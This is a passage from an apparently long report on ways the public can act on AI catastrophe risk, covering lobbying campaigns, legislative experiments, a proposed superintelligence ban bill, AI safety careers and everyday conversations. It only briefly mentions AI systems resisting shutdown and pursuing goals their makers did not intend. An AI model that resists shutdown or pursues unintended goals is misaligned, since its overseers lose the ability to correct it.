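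The best results so far come from Britain, where 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026, 93 of them in Westminster and the rest in devolved legislatures. On the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author compared this campaign with eight other British ones and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest. Their evaluation is separate from ControlAI's own report but not independent of the group. They disclose that they both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI could comment on their draft.

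The evaluators attribute the signatures mostly to meetings. ControlAI's staff held more than 160, and about 48.5 percent of the politicians they met who had not already supported the campaign signed afterwards. That rate would give about 78 signatures if every meeting had been with a different politician who had not already supported the campaign. The evaluators estimate that constituents' emails produced only 5 to 10 signatures, or about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The remaining few dozen politicians signed without a meeting or before one began, and some may have done so in response to ControlAI's own emails.

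Emails look more effective when compared with staff work by the hour. At two minutes each, 1,000 to 2,000 emails take 33 to 67 hours of the public's time. ControlAI had about three people working on the British parliament for 16 months, which is roughly 7,700 working hours, or about 100 hours for each of the 78 signatures. The comparison is crude because it ignores the staff who built the email tool, and the evaluators don't explain how they arrived at 5 to 10. Still, it gives no reason to think that spending two minutes on an email is a waste of time.

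Neither figure measures a causal effect. Politicians who agree to a meeting about superintelligence may already be worried about it, and some might have signed if ControlAI had only sent them the statement. An MP might also agree to meet because constituents had written about the subject, and the evaluation would then count a signature that the letters helped to produce as a result of the meeting. ControlAI could test the effect of letters by asking subscribers in a random half of constituencies to write before its staff requested meetings, then comparing how many MPs in each half agreed to meet and how many signed.

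Getting legislators to sign a statement is also short of getting a law passed. The British statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems but doesn't ask for a ban on superintelligence. Since the campaign began, the House of Lords has held two debates on the subject, and a cross-party group of MPs has proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. The Commons had not considered the amendment when the evaluation appeared. Over roughly the same period, the evaluators counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI concentrates on ordinary MPs, who can press ministers but rarely decide what a government will propose.

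One campaign in the comparison, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, won a law largely through letters. It began in 2005 and got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs in favour of binding climate targets. A climate bill was on the government's agenda 18 months later and became law in 2008. But more than 100 organisations had joined the campaign, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was real, whereas ControlAI often has to explain what superintelligence is.

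### Experiments on legislators' votes

The best evidence that contact changes votes comes from experiments on issues other than AI. In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) randomly assigned Michigan state legislators either to be contacted by constituents about a specific bill or to a control group. Contact made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill, according to the working paper quoted by Washington Monthly.

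*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) compares legislators who received at least one call with those who received none. The effect didn't depend on their party, their gender or how competitive their district was. An earlier experiment by Bergan, from 2009, found a larger effect of 20 points, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post that reviews both experiments.

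The legislators responded to ordinary voters, which is good news for people like the engineer. It is less clear how far the finding extends to AI. State legislators usually get much less mail than members of Congress, so a few calls stand out more. The calls also concerned a bill that was coming to a vote, whereas many messages about superintelligence ask for a law that is not close to a vote. And companies that expect a ban to cost them billions of dollars will lobby harder than the opponents of most state bills. Bergan wrote that researchers know little about advocacy campaigns compared with election campaigns.

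*Writing Your Representatives* uses the experiments to estimate that changing the outcome of a vote would take 17,000 messages in the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million in Congress. ControlAI's 195,000 messages are about 9 percent of the estimate for Congress, and they weren't all about one vote. The estimate depends on assumptions about how an effect in the Michigan legislature carries over to Congress, and the post's author has only weak to moderate confidence in the conclusion. Even if it is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, a campaign of the present size would need many more messages or a close vote.

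Legislators may also vote against public opinion because they don't know what it is. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in 2008. They gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted.

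Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, pointed out that the original analysis didn't account for legislators sharing the results with colleagues. If they did, both halves of the legislature received some of the information, and simply comparing them could understate the effect.

Butler and Nickerson tested the effect of a district poll, which is harder for a legislator to dismiss as the work of a vocal few than letters are. National surveys find that large majorities support AI safety standards, but a member of Congress may assume that their own district is different. A group with enough money could survey some districts, send the results to their legislators and ask constituents to mention them when they call. This would backfire in a district where most people opposed the policy, since the legislators in New Mexico followed local opinion whether it was for or against.

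### Letters that a chatbot wrote

Legislators can learn something from a personal letter partly because it takes effort to write. Someone who spends an evening on one probably cares about the subject and may remember the reply at the next election. A chatbot can now write the same letter in seconds, and a thousand more, each with a different story.

In *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators respond differently to emails written by AI. In 2020 they sent more than 7,000 state legislators about 32,000 emails, some written by people and others by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The reply rate for the AI-written emails was only about two percentage points lower.

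Many offices send standard replies to nearly everyone, so a reply doesn't show that an email changed a legislator's mind. The experiment shows only that AI-written emails could pass as ordinary mail. It also took place when few people had used a language model, and staff now have far more reason to suspect that AI wrote an email. Many staff also use AI themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August 2026 that congressional offices were using it to sort constituent mail, among other tasks.

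RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* describes an early example of how a large volume of AI-assisted messages could burden local government. When a go-kart track in Sydney feared losing its lease, its supporters, with help from AI, sent the city council 3,682 submissions. The previous record for a development application was 800. Although the submissions averaged fewer than 100 words each, the operator boasted that staff would need 45 days to read them.

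Suppose a congressional office receives 100 letters about an AI bill, each with its own story. A few years ago, each sender would probably have spent half an hour writing. If 80 of them now spend a minute with a chatbot and staff can't tell which letters those are, sensible staff will treat every letter as weaker evidence of concern. This most hurts the 20 people who wrote their own letters. The other 80 are still real constituents who wanted to send a message, so their letters should count at least as much as form letters, if the office can confirm that the senders exist.

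No experiment yet shows how much staff have begun to discount letters because a chatbot may have written them. Distrust of mass email is older than chatbots, as the 2010 staff survey shows, and Neblo told Congress that digital messages can seem less authentic to staff because they are so easy to send. If personal letters lose value, visits and questions at public meetings should become relatively more useful, because a chatbot can't show up in person. Those are also the actions that people who lack confidence are most likely to avoid.

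AI could also help such people write their own letters. The nurse might ask a chatbot to explain a safety bill and check whether she had understood it, then write the letter herself. This would increase her internal political efficacy, and the letter would still contain something only she could say. If the chatbot wrote the letter, she might send it sooner but be no better prepared for a follow-up call.

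### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders and Casar bill gives people something definite to ask for. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, describe these main provisions:

- a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity
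- a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules and a process for reviewing models
- powers for the agency to monitor the most advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown
- up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban or the pause, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies
- a US policy of seeking international agreements, and using tools such as export controls, to stop anyone else from building superintelligence

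Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. Employees of several AI companies endorsed it. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that it faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on even milder rules. Some safety advocates also have reservations. In Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

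Del Schlangen makes a more specific criticism in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can automate research to build smarter AI. On that description, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already have. Some supporters would welcome this, because they want to stop AI from improving itself before it reaches superintelligence. But constituents who support the bill as a ban on future AI should know that opponents could fairly say it also bans current systems.

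The bill had not passed by late November, and it will expire if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Anyone writing to support it therefore has only a few weeks. Casar has said that he wants a "skinny bill" in the new Congress aimed at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and that it might attract Republican support.

### What a named bill does to people's confidence

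A named bill makes a letter easier to write. "Please cosponsor S. 5493" is a complete request, and the sponsors have already worked out what the rules should say. A named bill should therefore raise self-efficacy, and perhaps internal political efficacy as well, since a person can read a one-page summary and decide whether they agree. The writer can also tell more easily whether the letter succeeded, because a legislator either cosponsors the bill or doesn't, whereas a promise to "take AI safety seriously" commits them to almost nothing.

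Asking for a specific bill could raise or lower response efficacy. Someone who doubted that "regulation" would help may find a ban backed by inspections and prison sentences more convincing. The student who expects developers abroad to carry on may not, because the bill can only instruct the US government to seek agreements with other countries. Supporters can also find fault with a bill's text, whereas a vague request lets each of them imagine a policy they believe in.

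A more serious objection is that asking people to support a bill that will probably fail could teach them that writing is useless. The bill's poor odds give people reason to doubt that Congress will act, though not that the bill would reduce the risk if it passed. Many Americans are already less confident about the first, and in Hart and Feldman's climate experiment, news stories increased this doubt more easily than they reduced it. Someone who gets a form reply to their first letter and then reads that the bill has failed may not write again.

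Supporters can argue that a bill is useful even if it never becomes law. In *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026), Sanders says, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now." Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* treated the announcement as a sign that he sees an audience for much more aggressive AI policy, whatever happens to the bill. On this view, a letter succeeds if it makes a legislator take a position. Campaigns can tell volunteers this before they write, because people who expect a modest result, such as one more cosponsor, will cope better with defeat than people who expect a quick ban.

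That reply works only if campaigns are honest about the odds, and they have some reason not to be, because asking people to help win one cosponsor is less exciting than asking them to help save humanity. A skinny bill would have a better chance of passing, which would make honesty easier. But it would also ban less, so even if people became more hopeful that Congress would pass it, they might be less sure that it would be enough.

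## Changing career to work on AI safety

A career in AI safety takes far more time than a letter to a legislator, which takes an evening at most. In Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Your Biggest Lever*, Benjamin Todd explains that 80,000 Hours, which he cofounded, is named for the length of a typical career, 2,000 hours a year for 40 years. Someone who wrote letters for an hour a week for 40 years would spend about 2,080 hours on them, less than 3 percent of that total.

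### The argument for switching

80,000 Hours argues that career choice is usually the decision that most shapes a person's effect on the world, because working time is their largest resource. Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* recommends working on problems that are big, solvable and neglected, since an extra person can achieve most there. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the top problem since 2016 and made it the focus of its work in early 2025, a decision it called a bet that might not pay off.

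It is unclear how neglected the problem still is, because estimates of how many people work on it differ. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 400 people worked on AI safety full time in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, about 600 of them in technical research. It added up staff at a list of organisations. Readers found that the list left out many Chinese groups, but also that it counted 25 people at a research centre where, according to someone who works there, much of the work is on broader questions of ethics and the humanities. Based on his knowledge of the organisations, Todd thinks that thousands of people work on misalignment alone, meaning the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a forecaster, but they were unpublished when he wrote.

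The case for joining AI safety because few people work on it gets weaker as the field grows. If every doubling of the field brought the same amount of progress, one more person in a field of 1,100 would add about 36 percent as much as one more in a field of 400 (400 ÷ 1,100), and one more in a field of 5,000 would add 8 percent as much. Real progress won't follow this rule exactly, but anyone who read in 2022 that almost nobody was working on AI safety should expect to make less difference by joining now, unless the problem has become more urgent since.

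*How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), an article on the 80,000 Hours website, places AI in a line of breakthroughs like the plough and the steam engine. In May 2026, Todd told Qureshi in an interview that some of the forecasters with the best records on AI saw about a 10 percent chance that AI research would become automated that year. Jack Clark of Anthropic had put the chance at 60 percent by the end of 2028. Todd thinks that automation could then squeeze about five years of progress into one, which would leave much less time to influence how AI develops. Qureshi told him that some people have joked that his book should be called *8,000 Hours* because the next few years matter so much.

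Todd recommends a wider range of jobs than he used to. He still wants more technical researchers, but he says many organisations now have most trouble filling operations jobs, which include management, accounting and hiring. They also need people in communications, from press officers to independent writers, and in policy and government. He thinks someone with no background in AI can get into such a role within a couple of months.

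### From a video to a job

A newcomer might start with a video or an article, then ask 80,000 Hours for advice. The next step is often an introductory course, such as one from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, followed by a fellowship, a period of supervised and often paid work. Todd also suggests asking people at an organisation what would make someone a strong candidate in three months, and completing a project to show employers.

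Several of these steps have published figures. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reports on the organisation's YouTube channel, which Messinger runs. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers applications to its research fellowship, which is one of the best known and places about 120 people with mentors in each round.

| Step | Number | How it was counted |
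|---|---|---|
| Views of a video about superintelligence | 8.9 million by December 2025 | Views, so one person can count several times |
| 80,000 Hours newsletter subscribers | 562,535 at the end of 2024 | 80,000 Hours' own records |
| Applications for career advice | 9,444 in 2024 | 80,000 Hours' own records |
| Advice calls | 1,317 in 2024 | 80,000 Hours' own records |
| Applications to MATS | 2,203 for summer 2026 | MATS's records, with duplicates removed |
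| MATS offers | 126 for summer 2026 | MATS's records |
| Placements through the 80,000 Hours job board | About 181 in the latest survey | Reports from employers |

Except for the pair of rows on advice and the pair on MATS, the rows cover different people and years, so dividing one by another wouldn't give the share who go on to the next step. 80,000 Hours says it held roughly one call for every three applications in 2020 and one for every seven in 2024. It has since raised its standard for accepting people, and says a shortage of staff is the main reason it doesn't offer more calls.

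It is harder to say how many people end up with a job. The 181 placements come from 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025, which describes a survey of 91 organisations. They include fellowships and volunteer work, and some are probably outside AI, because the job board also lists posts on problems such as global health. But 80,000 Hours expects its records to miss many placements, since people don't always report how they found a job.

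The largest figure comes from 80,000 Hours. More than 3,000 people have told the organisation that its advice led them to a career in which they could do more good. That total covers every cause since the organisation began, and it relies on people's own judgment of why they changed career. Some reported changes don't last or never happen. High Impact Professionals, which advises people in mid-career, removed a few from its totals in 2025 because they had not happened.

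80,000 Hours applies a stricter test to its headhunting, which involves sending employers lists of possible candidates. It counts a success only if the person hired hadn't applied and wasn't already under consideration. By mid-2025, it knew of about 24 placements from 491 searches since 2023 where its list had made some difference of this kind. The numbers for the rest of its work would probably be much lower if it could apply the same test to them.

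Fellowships seem to lead to jobs more reliably. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looked up more than 600 former fellows on LinkedIn, and around 80 percent appeared to have gone on to work in AI safety. That figure may be too high, because people who left the field have less reason to list the fellowship on their profiles. A survey of MATS alumni has a similar weakness, because the 123 people who answered were disproportionately the successful ones. Fellowships also choose the strongest applicants, many of whom might have found work in the field anyway.

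### What the call tells everyone else

For people who are able to change career, working on AI safety addresses doubts that signing a petition or writing a letter leaves open. A software engineer who assumes that ministers listen only to companies can do technical research without a minister's attention. A student who expects developers abroad to carry on regardless might be encouraged that those developers could use a published safety method without signing a treaty, though the developers might not bother if it slowed them down. Changing career isn't an option for people who have already retired, such as a retired nurse.

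Most people are closer to the nurse's position. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of American adults, or about 195 million people, were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If AI safety had 10,000 paid jobs, all held by Americans, there would be one job for every 19,500 concerned adults.

80,000 Hours acknowledges this. Wiblin wrote in November 2026 that switching to full-time work on AI is fantastic for those who can do it, but "of course, most people can't". He then tells everyone else that they aren't powerless and offers the projects described earlier. But he presents them as what to do if changing jobs isn't an option, and a reader could easily see them as second best.

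According to Witte's theory, a frightened reader who can't do what the message recommends may try to stop thinking about the danger. But a call to change careers could also make people take the threat more seriously, or feel less alone with it, when they learn that others have given up good jobs to work on it.

Nobody seems to have tested which of these happens. The closest evidence is the response to 80,000 Hours' videos. About 97 percent of viewers who rated the superintelligence video liked it, but Messinger lists fear-mongering among the complaints about both that video and the next one. People who rate or comment on a video aren't typical of its viewers, and none of this shows whether viewers felt able to help. Messinger says her team has no good data on whether the videos change what people do. The team wants viewers to act on what they have learned but isn't sure what to ask them to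 do.

A career change can't be the answer for most of them, so they need another way to help. If one in every 10,000 views of the superintelligence video led someone to switch, 890 people would join the field, almost as many as the 2025 count found working in it.

80,000 Hours' experience with advertising also suggests that few people in a broad audience can change career to work on AI safety. It spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and sponsored YouTube videos. It then concluded that these were too expensive a way to find its most promising users, and planned to cut its yearly marketing budget from about $3 million to $1 million. That conclusion was about recruitment, and the same advertisements might have done well at getting people to write to Congress.

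People who try to switch mostly get rejected. Bandura thought people's own successes build self-efficacy, which suggests that rejection will make them less confident. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post updated in September 2026 by someone who has received several rejections, compares letters from more than 20 organisations. The post warns that rejection can drive people out of AI safety. Almost every letter invited the applicant to try again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, which is frustrating advice for someone who has already taken its courses. ML4Good, which runs training camps, did better. It wrote seven versions of its letter and suggested that overqualified applicants apply to teach instead.

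The post also shows how the call to change careers can look to an outsider. It describes one group of rejected applicants as probably "generally unskilled or not highly intelligent". The bottom row of its chart of ways into the field lists activities that need no one's permission, such as reading groups and replies to government consultations, but the chart treats them as first steps towards fellowships and jobs. This might put off someone who only wants to reply to a consultation.

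### Too many applicants

Competition has become much harder since the call to work on AI safety became popular. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that the MATS fellowship accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. The 2025 rate was about 7 percent among people who finished every stage of the application. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 5.7 percent of applicants. Together, AI safety fellowships expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the 2025 count of people in the entire field.

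When many good candidates want the same job, the one who gets it makes less difference by taking it. If the best candidate would do 100 units of useful work in a year and the runner-up 95, the best candidate adds only 5 units by accepting, plus whatever the runner-up achieves elsewhere. Someone who assumes the job would otherwise stay empty would count all 100 units as their own effect.

Defenders of the call reply that most of the surplus applicants are beginners. Employers struggle to find senior researchers who can supervise others and experienced managers who can run a growing organisation. They may get hundreds of applications for an operations job and find almost nobody suitable. An accountant with 15 years' experience could therefore be harder to replace than a gifted computer science graduate. A larger pool of applicants also lets programmes choose better people, and MATS says its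 fellows' technical ability has risen steadily.

This is a good reply, but it narrows the call to change careers. A young person who has just become worried about AI would learn from it that the field mainly needs someone older. Non-technical work isn't easy to get into either. MATS made offers to 6.4 percent of applicants to its empirical research track and 3.8 percent of applicants to policy and strategy, though some people applied to both. Promoting career changes more widely doesn't necessarily bring in the missing senior staff. Employers told 80,000 Hours that its job board was sending them more weak candidates than in 2024, although about a fifth of their top candidates still came from it.

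### Jobs at AI companies

Some AI safety jobs are at companies trying to build superintelligence. Critics argue that taking one can do more harm than good, because it helps the company build dangerous systems before anyone has prepared for them. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, recommends some of these jobs on his blog Cold Takes but calls the objection reasonable. He warns people considering any job in the field that their work "will almost certainly be useless (or harmful) according to someone".

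The case for working at these companies is that staff can find problems early and influence decisions that outsiders hear about only later. If Hobbhahn is right that ordinary people are powerless over AI, such jobs are among the few that matter. Staff can also press publicly for a slowdown, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did, and their signatures got more attention because of where they worked.

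Someone who protects an AI company's models from theft probably makes the world safer, but someone who makes its models better at designing new ones may not. Many jobs fall between these. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces some risks, but it also makes the model easier to sell, and the income pays for the next model. An applicant could ask what the company would do differently if nobody filled the post. The job looks worth doing if the company would release the same system on the same day with less testing, but the case against taking it is stronger if the company would have to delay the release.

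### The cost to the person

Applying takes a lot of unpaid time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on a single application to MATS, including 13 on forms for particular mentors and 3 on a work test, and didn't get a place. If each of the 2,077 people who received no offer in summer 2026 had spent only 4 hours applying, together they would have spent more than four years of full-time work.

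People who are offered a place may still have to move or give up a secure job. Most AI safety jobs are in the United States and Britain, and policy jobs often require living in Washington or Brussels or holding a particular citizenship. MATS pays its fellows $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel, which is generous for a student. But its next round lasts 12 weeks, so a parent who left a permanent job for it would earn nearly $18,000 and have no promise of work afterwards.

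The move can also go faster than people expect. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* is by someone who had assumed every job in AI safety needed years of preparation, then found one three months after resigning. The author now thinks the switch is fairly easy for people who show initiative and accept some trade-offs, but admits the story may not apply to anyone else. The account may be out of date, since the job search was in 2023. People who apply for months and give up are also less likely to write about it.

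The advice may change after someone has acted on it. A reader asked Todd about the complaint that 80,000 Hours often revises recommendations that people base their careers on. He replied that the best opportunities change as the situation does, and that after ChatGPT appeared the organisation had been too slow to recommend AI more strongly. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't help people who retrained or moved abroad to follow the earlier advice, because they can't change course as easily as 80,000 Hours can. Skills such as management and clear writing reduce this risk because they are useful in other fields.

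### Work that AI may do itself

80,000 Hours tells people to change careers quickly because AI may soon automate AI research. That is also a reason not to train as a researcher, since a doctorate that starts in 2027 would probably end in 2031 or later, and Clark thinks AI research will more likely than not be automated by the end of 2028. Some people in the field doubt that new safety researchers have time to produce results, so they already steer technically skilled newcomers towards problems that governments need to solve before they can regulate AI.

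Todd told Qureshi that nobody knows the timing, and that people should plan for different possibilities depending on their career stage. A senior official has influence now and should use it in case the change comes by 2029. A new graduate has little influence yet and may do more good if progress takes decades, so it makes sense for some graduates to spend time building skills.

He also argues that automating part of a job often increases demand for the people who do it. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so AI that reads scans has made them more productive without replacing them, and there are now more of them. If AI halves the time needed for a third of a job, the whole job takes five-sixths as long, and a person can do 20 percent more work. Similarly, the number of bank tellers rose for 20 years because cash machines made branches cheaper to open, but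 fell once customers could bank on their phones.

The example of bank tellers is worrying as well as reassuring, because the same sequence could take far less than 20 years in AI research. One important difference from banking is that if an AI system produces a proof that its successor is safe, someone other than the system has to decide whether to trust it. People who already understand the research would be best placed to do this. So an experienced engineer who could start this year has good reason to consider technical work, while someone who would need five years of training might do better to look at policy or communications.

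## Talking with friends and family

Nearly anyone can bring up AI risk with a friend. The retired nurse may not be able to explain in an email what safety rules should require, but she could tell her sister over lunch that AI worries her. She wouldn't need an employer to hire her or an official to read her email. Low self-efficacy should therefore stop fewer people from talking than from writing letters or changing careers. She would find it harder to believe that the conversation could make a catastrophe less likely, since her sister has no power over AI companies either.

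### How a conversation could influence a government

Wiblin puts talking to friends, family and colleagues first on his list of projects, and he complains that many people skip it. He starts from polls in which large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast. He sees a problem in that most of these people don't yet consider the issue extremely important. He thinks the US government would go as far as stopping a race to superintelligence only if AI risk were among the country's top two or three priorities.

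Wiblin argues that when someone raises the subject with a person who trusts them, the listener takes it as a sign that sensible people worry about it. Some listeners then raise it with others. As more people speak, voters come to care more about the issue, and politicians begin to fear being blamed for ignoring a warning. He says attitudes have already begun to shift in this way. A conversation could also have a more direct effect if it led someone to take a full-time job in AI safety.

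Some evidence suggests that people worry about AI without giving it much thought. The Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. In December 2022, 7 percent included AI, and in the latest survey 24 percent did. The group calls its method rough, because some people don't take all the questions seriously and some contradict themselves. The survey also covers only 300 people, and it doesn't count someone who ranks AI fourth. Still, 24 percent is far below the 73 percent who told Quinnipiac, when asked, that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. The nurse's sister may already agree that AI is dangerous. If so, the conversation would only need to make her care more.

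How far concern about AI risk spreads depends on how many others each newly concerned person persuades. If half of them each persuade one other person, each new person leads to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 more on average. If nine in ten do, each leads to nine more. If each persuades more than one person on average, concern keeps growing until few people are left to persuade. Nobody has measured this average for AI. Concern has risen, but news about AI could have caused the rise without anyone talking to a friend.

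### What climate conversations seem to do

*Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science* (Goldberg, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 1,263 US adults in early 2015 and a follow-up about seven months later, which 72 percent of them answered. Both surveys asked how often people discussed global warming with family and friends, and what percentage of climate scientists they thought believed in human-caused warming.

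People who reported discussing global warming more in the first survey gave higher estimates of scientific agreement in the second, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier estimates. People who thought scientists agreed also went on to discuss global warming more. Higher estimates of agreement were linked to more worry and more acceptance that humans cause warming. Goldberg and colleagues call this a feedback loop.

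Discussion and perceived agreement reinforced each other only weakly. Someone who was one standard deviation higher on discussion ended up 0.08 standard deviations higher on perceived agreement, and the effect in the other direction was 0.10. An extra standard deviation of discussion would therefore lead, through perceived agreement, to less than 0.01 standard deviations of further discussion (0.08 × 0.10). The effect of discussion on worry through perceived agreement was about 0.02. These are averages over ordinary conversations, many of which were probably brief or with people who already agreed.

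Goldberg and colleagues interpret the results as cause and effect, but they didn't assign anyone to have a conversation. People who follow the news closely might talk more about the climate and also learn more about it over the next seven months. The survey also didn't record who raised the subject or what people said, so some may have convinced themselves while explaining it to someone else.

Conversations about climate change influenced people partly by teaching them that scientists agree, but AI researchers agree much less about catastrophe. In a 2023 survey cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 5 percent, while the mean estimate was 16 percent. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that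 only a small share of researchers mentioned existential threats when describing their biggest worry in their own words, while nearly a quarter of the answers were about misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Someone talking to a relative can truthfully say that many experts take extinction seriously, but not that they agree it is likely. The relative might find a 5 percent chance alarming, or might be relieved that it is so low.

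### Thinking that nobody else cares

Conversation could also correct pluralistic ignorance, the mistake that kept the ten worried engineers quiet in the earlier example. For *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 US adults in spring 2021 to guess what share of Americans worried about climate change and what share supported each of four climate policies. They compared the guesses with national polls from the same year.

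| View | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Support a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies | 67% | 37% |
| Support wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support fully renewable electricity by 2035 | 66% | 40% |
| Support a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Between 79 and 88 percent of people guessed too low on each question. People in every state guessed too low, and they were no better at guessing opinion in their own state than in the whole country. People with doctorates were wrong by 27 percentage points on average, barely less than the 28 points for people who had reached the last year of school without a diploma.

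Such mistakes could weaken collective efficacy. In an account from Princeton University (2022), Sparkman describes people who support a policy but think others don't, and conclude that in a democracy they can do little except perhaps persuade their peers. They may not even try to persuade them. According to the spiral of silence theory, people who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their view look even rarer and gives a loud minority more influence.

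A small difference in one person's willingness to speak can decide whether people break such a silence. Suppose all ten members of a walking group worry about AI catastrophe. One will mention it unprompted, another will speak up after hearing one person, another after hearing two, and so on. The first remark then gets all ten talking. But if the second member needs to hear two people first, the other nine stay silent. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a paper about groups of AI agents, summarises a similar argument by Timur Kuran that political regimes that survive because people hide their views can collapse suddenly once people learn how many others privately disagree.

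Correcting the mistake has achieved less than this would suggest. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler et al., 2025) studied 3,653 people in 11 countries. They underestimated how many of their compatriots accepted human-caused climate change, by about 8 percentage points in Indonesia and 21 in Brazil. Telling some participants the true figure made them slightly more willing to express their opinion, but the effect was so small that it may have been zero. It did little for the other outcomes, including willingness to change one's lifestyle and the belief that fellow citizens could help reduce climate change.

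The underestimates may not be specific to climate change either. Across five experiments with 5,081 people, *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* found that participants underestimated broad support for climate action but overestimated how many people donated or took political action. The way people generally estimate proportions could explain both errors, since someone who is unsure tends to guess too low for common things and too high for rare ones. Correcting the errors had some effect on people's stated willingness to donate but didn't change what they gave.

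If people make the same mistakes about AI, they might be encouraged to learn how many others are worried but discouraged to learn how few have written to a legislator. But these experiments only gave people statistics. When her sister says "I'm worried too", the nurse also learns that she has someone to talk to, and perhaps someone who would come with her to a meeting.

### Whether people underestimate concern about AI

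No published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked Americans how often they discuss AI catastrophe or how many others they think are worried about it. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,519 US adults in October 2025 how risky AI would be. Forty-nine percent rated it very or extremely risky for society, 35 percent for the average American and 24 percent for themselves. These ratings show who people think is at risk, but not whether they think their neighbours are worried.

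There are reasons to expect people to underestimate how much others worry about AI. *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (Law and Syropoulos, 2025) found that Americans underestimate how much others care about future generations, a concern close to the fear of extinction. Sparkman and colleagues note that perceptions of public opinion can lag behind actual opinion, particularly when opinion has changed recently but policy hasn't, which describes AI fairly well.

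People have more chances to learn what others think about AI than about climate change. *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* (Simon, 2026) found that about 10 percent of stories in more than 1,600 English-language news outlets mentioned AI between January 2025 and June 2026, while about 2 percent mentioned climate change. Politically divided families may also find AI easier to discuss than the climate, since 47 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats in the survey by Eom and colleagues considered AI very or extremely risky for society.

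Pollsters could cheaply test whether people misjudge what others think about AI. Gottfried and colleagues report that a majority of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, so a future survey could ask people to guess that share as well as give their own view. It would need a separate question about extinction, because someone may know that plenty of people dislike AI but assume that hardly anyone thinks it could kill them.

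### The Harvard event

One public conversation about AI catastrophe, held at Harvard on 11 March 2026 in front of about 180 people, had a survey before and after it. Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presented the book's argument for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

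Kestin and Soares asked the audience to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent. Among the 89 who answered both surveys, the median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times. The researchers counted each range as its midpoint, which exaggerates the change in the median because it jumped 20 points once enough people had moved from the 40 to 60 percent range into the next one.

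People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. The table leaves out one person who had known nothing about it.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Estimate rose | Stayed the same | Fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
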